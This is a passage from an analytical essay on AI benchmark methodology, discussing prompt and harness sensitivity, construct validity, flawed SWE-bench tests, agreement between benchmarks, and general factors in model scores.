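Here θᵢ is the model's capability on the item, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the item's wording, r(h) is the effect of settings such as how randomly the model chooses tokens, g(c) is the effect of context such as earlier instructions, and εᵢ is random error. The dots stand for other influences. Running the same benchmark again reduces only the random error. To separate capability from the effect of wording, evaluators need several versions of each item, and they must assume that this effect averages to zero across the ways people would naturally phrase the item.

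Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with 20 variations of each question. A model's accuracy on the original wording differed from its average over the variations by up to 15 percentage points, in either direction. On a task about judging causes, a small Gemma model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it with the varied wording. The differences for GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, and its smaller version were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions. The effect may be smaller still in the best current models, which weren't tested.

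Suppose M solves 73% of the bugs with the publishers' prompt but averages 67% over 20 natural prompts. Harding and Sharadin would use 73%, or a higher figure if a better prompt exists. Jo and Wilson's version of average accuracy gives 67%, which puts M outside the category. I think the right figure depends on how the system will be used. A firm whose engineers will write their own prompts should use the average. A developer who will build the best prompt into a product should use the best score, but measure it again on new bugs, because picking the highest of 20 scores partly selects for luck.

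Theories of capability also differ in the counterfactuals they support. Jo and Wilson analysed the same test results with two theories that divide performance into skills. In one, the only possible explanation for poor film recommendations was weak social reasoning. The other included world knowledge as a separate skill, so missing knowledge could explain part of the failure, and the models' scores for social reasoning were markedly higher. Giving the models an encyclopedia of films might help if the second theory is right, but shouldn't help much if the first is.

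Some people would reply that benchmarks are engineering tools and don't need a theory. Jo and Wilson accept such uses but say that they still involve assumptions about which variation is noise. A developer comparing two versions of one model in one harness can probably ignore most of these assumptions, but they are much harder to ignore when the claim concerns an untested model or harness.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

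ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal, and the score reflects how few actions they need compared with human testers. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the new model under two harnesses on the same day. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

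| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a category required a score of 80%, Astra would qualify at every setting in the Provider Adapter but at none in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, extra reasoning raised the score from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, still below the threshold. Runs in the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness.

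On Harding and Sharadin's account, succeeding under one set of good conditions is enough, so Astra has the ability if its moves count as trying. The Standard harness would then be like poor lighting for someone inspecting vases. But ARC Prize has reasons to keep reporting the lower figure. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

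OpenAI prefers to test its models under the conditions in which it trains and sells them. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a large gain from similar changes. ARC Prize gives more weight to keeping tests similar across models, while OpenAI gives more weight to making the test similar to its products.

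Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the like-for-like gap was about 55 points instead of 92. Comparing the models at their best would require Sol's score with retained reasoning on the same games as Astra's, but its 38.3% is for the public set.

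ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and execute code. Astra built maze solvers, planners and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such help.

### Elicitation or new learning

Astra has scored 62.7% and, when run in the Provider Adapter, 99.9%. Before that run, the higher score was already achievable through elicitation, but nobody had observed it. Other performance requires a model to learn something new. Many claims that a system "would succeed" depend on where the boundary between elicitation and new learning lies.

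One could count a model as the same only if its weights haven't changed. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned (further trained) model as a different model. Extra computation at test time doesn't change the weights, so by this standard the model stays the same. If M has a 30% chance of repairing a certain bug on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time, though someone still has to recognise which repair works.

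Even without new training, the gains can be large. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of a small Qwen model before and after the later stage of training that strengthens skills such as mathematics. They averaged the difference over a set of questions, converted it to fit a larger model's internal representations, and added it to that model's activity as it worked. The larger model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, while the version of it that had gone through the later training scored 67.8%. They distinguish latent abilities, which prompting or this kind of steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training, and conclude that their method amplifies latent ones. Although the added signal came from another model's training, it was one adjustment per layer, the same for every question, so it can't have contained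 the solutions. The larger model probably had most of the skill already.

Unchanged weights still can't be the whole test, because M can learn a new skill from its prompt. A prompt might include the manual for a programming language that M has never seen, and M might learn enough from it to repair bugs in that language. Training can also change M's weights without giving it any new repair skill. For example, a few training examples might only teach M to save its edits where the scorer looks for them.

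Another approach is to count successes over many attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, treat a problem as beyond a model if the model never solves it in 128 attempts, and as within its capability if the model solves it at least one time in eight. They trained small models on single operations in four algebraic systems, rewarding correct answers, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the chains the models had never solved in 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable by this standard after training, with an average success rate of about 60%.

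Wang and colleagues explain this by multiplying the success rates of the individual steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete a five-step chain 0.3⁵ of the time, or about 0.24%. Raising the rate for each step to 70% raises the rate for the chain to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A model can therefore go from almost never solving the whole problem to sometimes solving it without learning any new kind of step.

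They call the result a new capability. They also review work by other researchers who think this kind of training mostly brings out what a model could already do. Some of those researchers found that trained models solve fewer problems than the original models when both have many attempts. The 128-attempt test could also miss a low success rate. A model with a 0.24% success rate would have about a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and about a 91% chance in 1,000. Whether the ability looks new can therefore depend on how many attempts the evaluators run. Even if the two sides agreed on every success rate, they could disagree about what counts as new.

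Asking how many resources an intervention requires and what information it supplies is more useful. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computation needed for fine-tuning could measure how difficult an ability is to elicit. If a tiny fraction of the original training computation is enough, the model probably had the ability already. This measure can mislead on its own, because giving a model a file of leaked answers also takes little computation. So evaluators should also test the fine-tuned model on items unlike its training examples. Suppose 100 sample repairs raise M's score from 73% to 85%. If M improves just as much on kinds of bug that the samples didn't include, most of the skill probably came from its earlier training, whereas improvement only on the included kinds suggests that M learned them from the samples.

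Fine-tuning can also damage other skills. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama and Gemma models became worse at some single operations they had previously done well. A fine-tuned version of M that passes a new test may therefore no longer pass the old one, and its success doesn't show that any single version could pass both.

The amount of elicitation to allow depends on who will use the system. A firm that buys access to M may be able to change only the prompts and tools. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune M, so fine-tuning matters to developers deciding whether to release the weights. The claim "M could solve 160 of the 200 items" is too indefinite to test because it sets no limit on how much training someone might give M first. A testable version is "M would solve 160 of the 200 items with a debugger, twice the text limit and no further training."

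## Do benchmark categories measure the capabilities they name?

Evaluators who claim that M "can repair software" have to decide what its score measures, a question they can leave open when they test whether M would solve 160 of the 200 items with a debugger. The claim is about a capability, and nobody observes a capability directly. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and personality. They use the word "construct" for the unobserved property that a test is meant to measure, and since the 1950s they have disagreed about what makes a test a valid measure of a construct.

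### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological" network of predicted relations. A network for software repair might predict that models with high repair scores are also good at explaining what code does, and that repair scores are unrelated to skill at translating poems. Evaluators support the benchmark by showing that such predictions hold. For an untested model, the network gives conditional predictions, such as that if the model explains code well, it will probably repair bugs well too. These predictions are only as reliable as the relations in the network, which may be accidental in Goodman's sense.

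In 1989 Samuel Messick applied the question of validity to the conclusions people draw from a test rather than to the test itself, and Michael Kane later refined this approach. In the usual procedure, as Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. On this account, M's score could be valid for predicting M's results on fresh public bugs but invalid for predicting the next model's results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. An official who uses a score for that purpose needs evidence about the risks as well as evidence that the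 score is accurate.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity* and considered it better than theories based on meaning and correlation. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions for temperature. The repair benchmark would meet them if models had some skill at tracing faults and differences in that skill caused the differences in their scores. An evaluator who showed how training computation affects the skill could then support the claim that M would have failed with half as much computation. This account fits counterfactual claims best of the three, but it also requires the most evidence.

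### The case for a network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity is the best available one for language models. He thinks the causal account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning.

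Defenders of the causal account could point to interpretability research, which looks for the internal components that produce a model's behaviour. Freiesleben replies that researchers have mostly explained narrow behaviours this way, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris. Defenders could instead say nobody should talk about measuring a capability until someone has shown it exists. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, since capability words help people describe and predict what models do. Defenders could also identify the capability with the behaviour itself, but this gives up most of the causal claim, because doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another.

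Freiesleben doesn't consider a further reply. Evaluators can get causal evidence without finding the component responsible, for example by giving a model extra training in tracing faults, as Khalidi's account of kinds suggests.

Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's argument-based account offers little help in working out what a construct such as reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. But many claims about untested cases don't involve a theoretical construct. For example, a firm that wants to know whether M will repair its next 200 bugs can describe those bugs and test M on a sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka used the argument-based account to analyse ImageNet and the Fragile Families Challenge, and Freiesleben mentions a proposal to treat the three accounts as complementary.

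In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers draw the network before they write any test items. He uses reasoning as his example and starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and use a weighted average of the scores to measure reasoning. They then check whether models with high reasoning scores also have high working-memory scores, as the theory predicts, and whether reasoning scores are unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores.

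If the correlations don't match, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the benchmarks or the network is at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have only begun to adopt good validation practices. That is sensible when a benchmark is badly made, but it could also lead researchers to dismiss evidence that a theory of human abilities doesn't fit machines. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need to change, and that changing it changes what "reasoning" means. Two research groups with different networks could then both predict that the next model will reason well, but mean different things by "reason".

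Borsboom and colleagues objected that few psychological terms have a network rich enough to pick out a single construct. Freiesleben answers that psychologists struggle to give the same people many tests, whereas evaluators can easily run many benchmarks on the same models. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have used networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Evaluators will therefore have to do much of this work from scratch.

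### Missing parts and irrelevant influences

A test underrepresents a construct when it leaves out an important part of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model could do well on AIME and still fail problems that need the same reasoning with larger numbers.

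Scores can also depend on something other than the capability a benchmark is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require at least some answers in a structured format, such as JSON. A model that has solved the problem may still lose the mark by leaving out a bracket. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

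These faults cause different mistakes about later models. If the developer's next model is better at formatting, its score will rise even if its reasoning hasn't improved. However many later models pass a benchmark with no large numbers, their scores won't show whether they can handle large numbers.

### Correct repairs that fail

A scoring fault can make a claim wrong even for the model and items that evaluators tested. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

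In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow: they required details that a correct repair didn't need. One problem called for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two other faults. A further 5.1% had assorted other flaws.

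OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models passed flawed problems, apparently because they had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores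 on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

Suppose about the same share of the bugs in M's benchmark, 33 of 200, have tests that reject correct repairs. A model that correctly repairs 80% of all the bugs would pass about 134 of the other 167, score 67% and miss the category "can repair software". A model that is worse at programming but remembered the required names could qualify. No assumption about later models or private code would correct either mistake.

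### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark builders support their claims. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

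Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, as with "harmlessness". In 61.2% of cases, the definition covered several abilities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks came from data that was easy to obtain, as did some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

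Builders gave at least some evidence of construct validity for just over half of the benchmarks (53.4%), and they compared results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities in 35.2% of cases. A network requires at least this kind of comparison, so for most of these benchmarks the published material was not enough to check even one predicted relation.

The reviewers often had to use judgement. For the 46 papers that two reviewers assessed, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The reviewers assessed what the builders reported, so a benchmark might measure its construct well even if nobody has shown that it does.

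### Do benchmarks with the same label agree?

If two benchmarks measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. If one measures reasoning and the other knowledge, their rankings should agree less, which is called discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) checked for both patterns in 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety.

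They grouped the benchmarks under 11 labels, such as "reasoning", "bias" and "refusal", by what their builders meant to measure. They then ran 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 items from each benchmark. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on output format, then compared the models' rankings on the remaining 48.

Capability benchmarks with the same label generally agreed, but those with different labels often agreed just as well, except for summarisation. Safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection often agreed weakly with others under the same label, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders.

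Desai and colleagues also looked at individual test items. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which items a model would get right, first using one ability score for both benchmarks and then using a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a prediction method rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. If the two benchmarks measure different things, separate scores should improve the predictions.

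| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate scores |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. Separate scores helped most for refusal and over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests), and models that do well on one of these tend to do badly on the other, so the method can detect a real difference.

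The scoring method also affected the results. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which another language model graded one benchmark but not the other, sharing a label no longer predicted higher agreement.

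BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, shows how a label can mislead. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy was more strongly correlated with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (average difference in correlation 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer that reported high BBQ accuracy as a sign of low bias might therefore mostly be reporting good reasoning.

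Weak agreement doesn't always mean that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety concepts may have several parts that needn't go together, and that their labels were broad because benchmark builders often describe their aims vaguely. Reasoning and knowledge scores agree strongly, but this doesn't prove that they measure one capability, because developers who improve one usually improve the other, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability. A knowledge score may predict reasoning well for the next model built in the usual way, but it could predict poorly for a small model trained mainly to reason, which looks facts up when it needs them. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, but every benchmark involved a single exchange, so none covered agent tasks like M's repairs.

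### Questionnaires and behaviour

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 language models established questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and morality in people. It paired each questionnaire with a task in which the same attitudes could affect the models' behaviour. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

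The questionnaires passed several of the usual checks. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people did, although many changed their answers when the order of the options was reversed. Correlations between the questionnaires also matched theory. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), and models that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37).

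The questionnaire scores nevertheless predicted behaviour poorly. Their correlations with the matched tasks were at best weakly positive, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that behaved worse tended to get better scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but described women in its letters with many stereotyped words about warmth and generosity. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more racial bias in their housing recommendations.

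The exact correlations are uncertain. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to differ significantly from zero on a conventional two-sided test, and models from the same family are not independent cases. Jung and colleagues also used only one task for each attitude. Still, classing a model as "low in sexism" by its questionnaire score gave no good reason to expect it to write fair reference letters.

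One possible explanation is that a blunt question about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. Another is that questionnaires written for people don't suit models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested the second explanation with 300 questions about things language models do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. Writing the questions for models didn't close the gap. The answers of 25 models formed five highly consistent scales, but the scales' average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09, and the highest, for wordiness, was 0.40.

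These results show the risk of relying on part of a network. Jung and colleagues found the predicted relations between questionnaires, but the scores didn't predict behaviour. Models may reproduce such relations because they have learned from text how people's attitudes correlate. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models real people's answers on one psychological scale and asked them to predict the same people's answers on six others. The predictions correlated in the same pattern as the human answers, but more strongly. Following all of Freiesleben's procedure would catch this problem, because it also requires researchers to check any score that stands in for a real-world outcome against that outcome.

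### Validity and prediction

People can make good predictions from a score without knowing which capability it measures. Cronbach and Meehl described a familiar kind of study in which an investigator gives a test, separately measures the outcome of interest in the same subjects, and calculates the correlation. A firm could do this with the benchmark scores of 30 models and their success rates on its own bugs. If the two were closely related, the firm could use the score to choose among new models of the same sort. The score might reflect a mixture of fault tracing, tool use and knowledge of Python, but if fixing the firm's bugs takes the same mixture, the score could predict success better than a pure measure of fault tracing.

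ImageNet's usual scoring rule gives a model full credit if the right label is among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model shown a miniature schnauzer could guess "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and get a perfect score. About 20% of the images also have more than one plausible label, although the benchmark accepts only one. Yet when researchers tested 16 models on other image-recognition tasks, the models ranked in almost the same order as on ImageNet. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, the ranking carries over much better than the absolute scores.

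A correlation found in past models also doesn't show when it will stop holding. Suppose that models that memorized more public code have also been better programmers in general. Scores inflated by memorization would then predict results on private code quite well. If a developer removed the benchmark's projects from its training data, its next model could score lower without being a worse programmer, and the firm would underrate it. The firm could foresee this only if it knew that memorization affects the scores, but the benchmark's name wouldn't have to be accurate. Someone who knew that a "repair" benchmark mostly measured memorization could correctly predict that a high scorer would do poorly on private code.

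So predictions about similar systems doing similar work don't require construct validity. When the training, tasks or tools change, evaluators need some idea of what produces the scores. A claim that depends on the category's name also requires the benchmarks to measure the capability it names.

Validity is also not enough on its own. Suppose the repair benchmark measures only skill at tracing faults. M's score then shows how skilled M is, but the developer's next model has no score yet. To predict that score, evaluators need to know how the changes in training will affect the skill. Even for M, the firm's work may require more than tracing faults, such as asking a customer what the program was supposed to do. And all the evidence that the benchmark measures fault tracing comes from models already tested, so a model trained in a new way might reach the same score by a shortcut, as BERT did.

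## Do patterns in past scores hold for new kinds of system?

Across thousands of scores from earlier models, those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. Categories based on a statistical factor rely on this pattern, and so do people who expect the next model to be better at everything. Whether the pattern will hold for a system built in a new way depends on what has caused it so far.

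### Factors and loadings

Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904. Scores on different mental tests correlated positively, and he proposed that a single variable, general intelligence, explained the correlations (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Researchers still disagree about whether this variable causes the scores or only summarises them.

Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus an error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the model as

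x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on all the benchmarks, f is the model's position on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that benchmark. L is a table of loadings, the amounts by which each score changes with each factor. Suppose there is one factor, every variable is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the loadings are 0.9 for bug repair and 0.8 for code explanation. A model one standard deviation above average on the factor should then be 0.9 standard deviations above average at repair and 0.8 above average at explanation. The two benchmarks will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

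Researchers don't observe f or L directly, so they estimate both from the correlations between scores. They usually name a factor after the benchmarks with the highest loadings on it, and give the same name to any category based on it. A factor on which every benchmark loads is called a general factor.

Principal component analysis, a similar method, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the largest share of the total variance. That total includes variance specific to each benchmark, whereas a factor is meant to account only for common variance, which benchmarks share. A component that accounts for 80% of the total variance is therefore a different finding from a factor that accounts for 80% of the common variance, although both are often cited as evidence of a general ability.

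### How a trend creates a factor

Suppose that repairing bugs and translating poems require unrelated skills, but developers improve both every year. Each score is then the sum of a trend, which depends only on release date, and separate variation of its own. Suppose also that, across models from several years, the trend has a variance of 4 and the separate variation has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 5, of which the two scores share 4, so their correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models with the same release date, the trend is constant and the correlation is about 0.

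Twelve unrelated skills of this kind would produce a strong general factor. Every pair of tests would correlate at 0.8, every test would have a loading of about 0.89, and the first principal component would explain (1 + 11 × 0.8)/12, or about 82%, of the total variance. A researcher who didn't check the release dates could easily mistake this factor for a single underlying ability.

Like the link between results on public and private code, the factor could support a forecast about the next model built in the usual way, but not the claim that extra training in translation would have made a model better at repairing bugs. It also wouldn't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month, because the one that translates better would be no more likely to program better. Model size can have the same effect as release date if larger models do better on every test.

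### The general factor and model size

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published the best-known early study of this kind in 2024. By Kearns's account, they started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for open models, and removed similar ones until 591 were left. Scores on their 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73. They first tried to divide the tests among abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They then got an acceptable fit with a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance and a smaller factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Model size explained about a quarter of the variation in the general factor. Krakauer notes that they preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" for what the models showed.

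Kearns suspected that general factors like this one mostly reflect model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. An ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance, and a curve based on size alone explained 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each task score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but a model that does well on one task for its size still tends to do well on others.

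Kearns then built his own model, which differs from the ordinary one by letting size influence the factors and by putting scores on a new scale that allows for guessing and for scores levelling off near 100%. Its two largest factors account for 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a third accounts for 14%. Kearns concludes that he has removed a dominant factor that was a proxy for size. But when he used the new scale without adjusting for size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale must have broken up the dominant factor. The three new factors also still rise with size.

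Kearns tested his model by leaving out one task at a time. He estimated each system's factors from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest-scoring 80% of systems to learn how the missing task related to those factors, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for observational scaling laws, a rival method that uses principal components, and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. Kearns's model did better than the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task about sequences of events. The large improvement over size alone is more convincing, and shows that scores contain information about other scores that size doesn't. But the test doesn't show that the factors would suit a new kind of system, because the top 20%'s results on the other 18 tasks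 had already helped to define those factors.

### The general factor and release date

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether four "economic" benchmarks, with tasks such as paid professional work and banking procedures, measured anything that eight other benchmarks didn't. He used a July 2026 copy of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model in the same harness. He counted each model at each reasoning setting as a separate configuration, and 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks. He adjusted for release date rather than model size because developers of the strongest models rarely publish their models' size.

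The first principal component explained 79.4% of the total variance, close to the 82% in the example of twelve unrelated skills. Only one factor was stronger than random data of the same size would usually produce, so Zhu kept only that one. He still had to extract three factors to measure how dominant the first was, and it explained 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained about half of the variation in this first factor.

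Zhu then removed the part of each score that a straight-line trend in release date could predict. If the general factor had been only a trend, its share should have collapsed. It fell by 14.9 percentage points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no drop to a very large one. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. He discloses that he chose the 15-point threshold after misreading Kearns's 72% and 41% as the effect of adjusting for size.

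Removing the time trend also removes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods. A smaller factor after the adjustment would mean that much of what the models' benchmark scores have in common can be predicted from their release dates. It wouldn't mean that the earlier scores were wrong about how capable the models were.

When Zhu applied a similar change of scale to the benchmarks scored as percentages, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%, the opposite of the effect in Kearns's data. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tests were different, but they make it risky to treat the number or size of the factors as a fact about the models alone.

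### One factor or several?

The four economic benchmarks had no factor of their own by Zhu's rule. In the three-factor version, after the adjustment for date, they did load mainly on the same factor, but so did some of the other benchmarks. A test of broad knowledge loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks (0.54 and 0.50), so "economic capability" would be a misleading name for that factor.

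Zhu also left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their simple average or three factors. With ridge regression, a linear method that limits how much weight each input can have, the average explained 77.1% of the variation and the factors explained 80.8%. The reduction in squared error was small (0.037, with an interval of 0.019 to 0.055) but probably not due to chance. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by cutoffs, the factors made the predictions worse (changes of −0.23 and −0.18).

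Zhu argues that the linear result deserves more weight because the linear methods predicted better overall. He also recommends running a predictive test alongside any search for factors. This seems reasonable, and trees may need more than 96 cases. But he didn't choose a method in advance, and an advantage that reverses when the method changes is weak evidence for several distinct capabilities. The factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so whatever a single average misses isn't specific to economic work.

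A developer couldn't use these results to claim that a new model belongs to a separate class of economically capable systems. A buyer could still use a varied set of scores to predict performance on GDPval, the benchmark of professional work, somewhat better than the average score would. However, Zhu checked these predictions only on models from the same leaderboard on the same day, so they might not hold for later models.

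### Did reasoning models break the pattern?

In September 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Krakauer argues that the general factor weakened around then. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Of these, 22 had results on the same four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and writing short programs. He divided the 22 models into four periods and calculated the first principal component of the scores in each.

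| Period | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is hard to interpret because the last figure comes from only four models. In samples of four, two unrelated tests have an average squared correlation of one third if scores are normally distributed. The first component of four unrelated tests would therefore explain, on average, somewhere between 50% and 71% of the variance. Krakauer's 64% is in that range, so the general factor could have weakened, disappeared or stayed as it was. The earlier 92% is well above the range for eight models, which is 36% to 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the last group, and he found no statistically reliable second component in any of the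 groups he could test.

He also added the models one at a time in order of release and recalculated the component at each step. On the same four benchmarks, its share stayed between about 92% and 95%. This doesn't rule out a late decline either. The early, weak models remain in the sample and score far below the later ones on every test, which keeps the correlations high even if the newest models differ from one another in more complicated ways.

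A five-benchmark version gives better evidence of change. It adds a test of graduate-level science and has seven models in each of the two middle periods, between which the component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising in different methods. But it came before the reasoning models, and seven models per period is still very few. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a test, their scores differ less, and random error makes up more of the remaining differences. That could lower the correlations even if the models' skills were as closely related as before.

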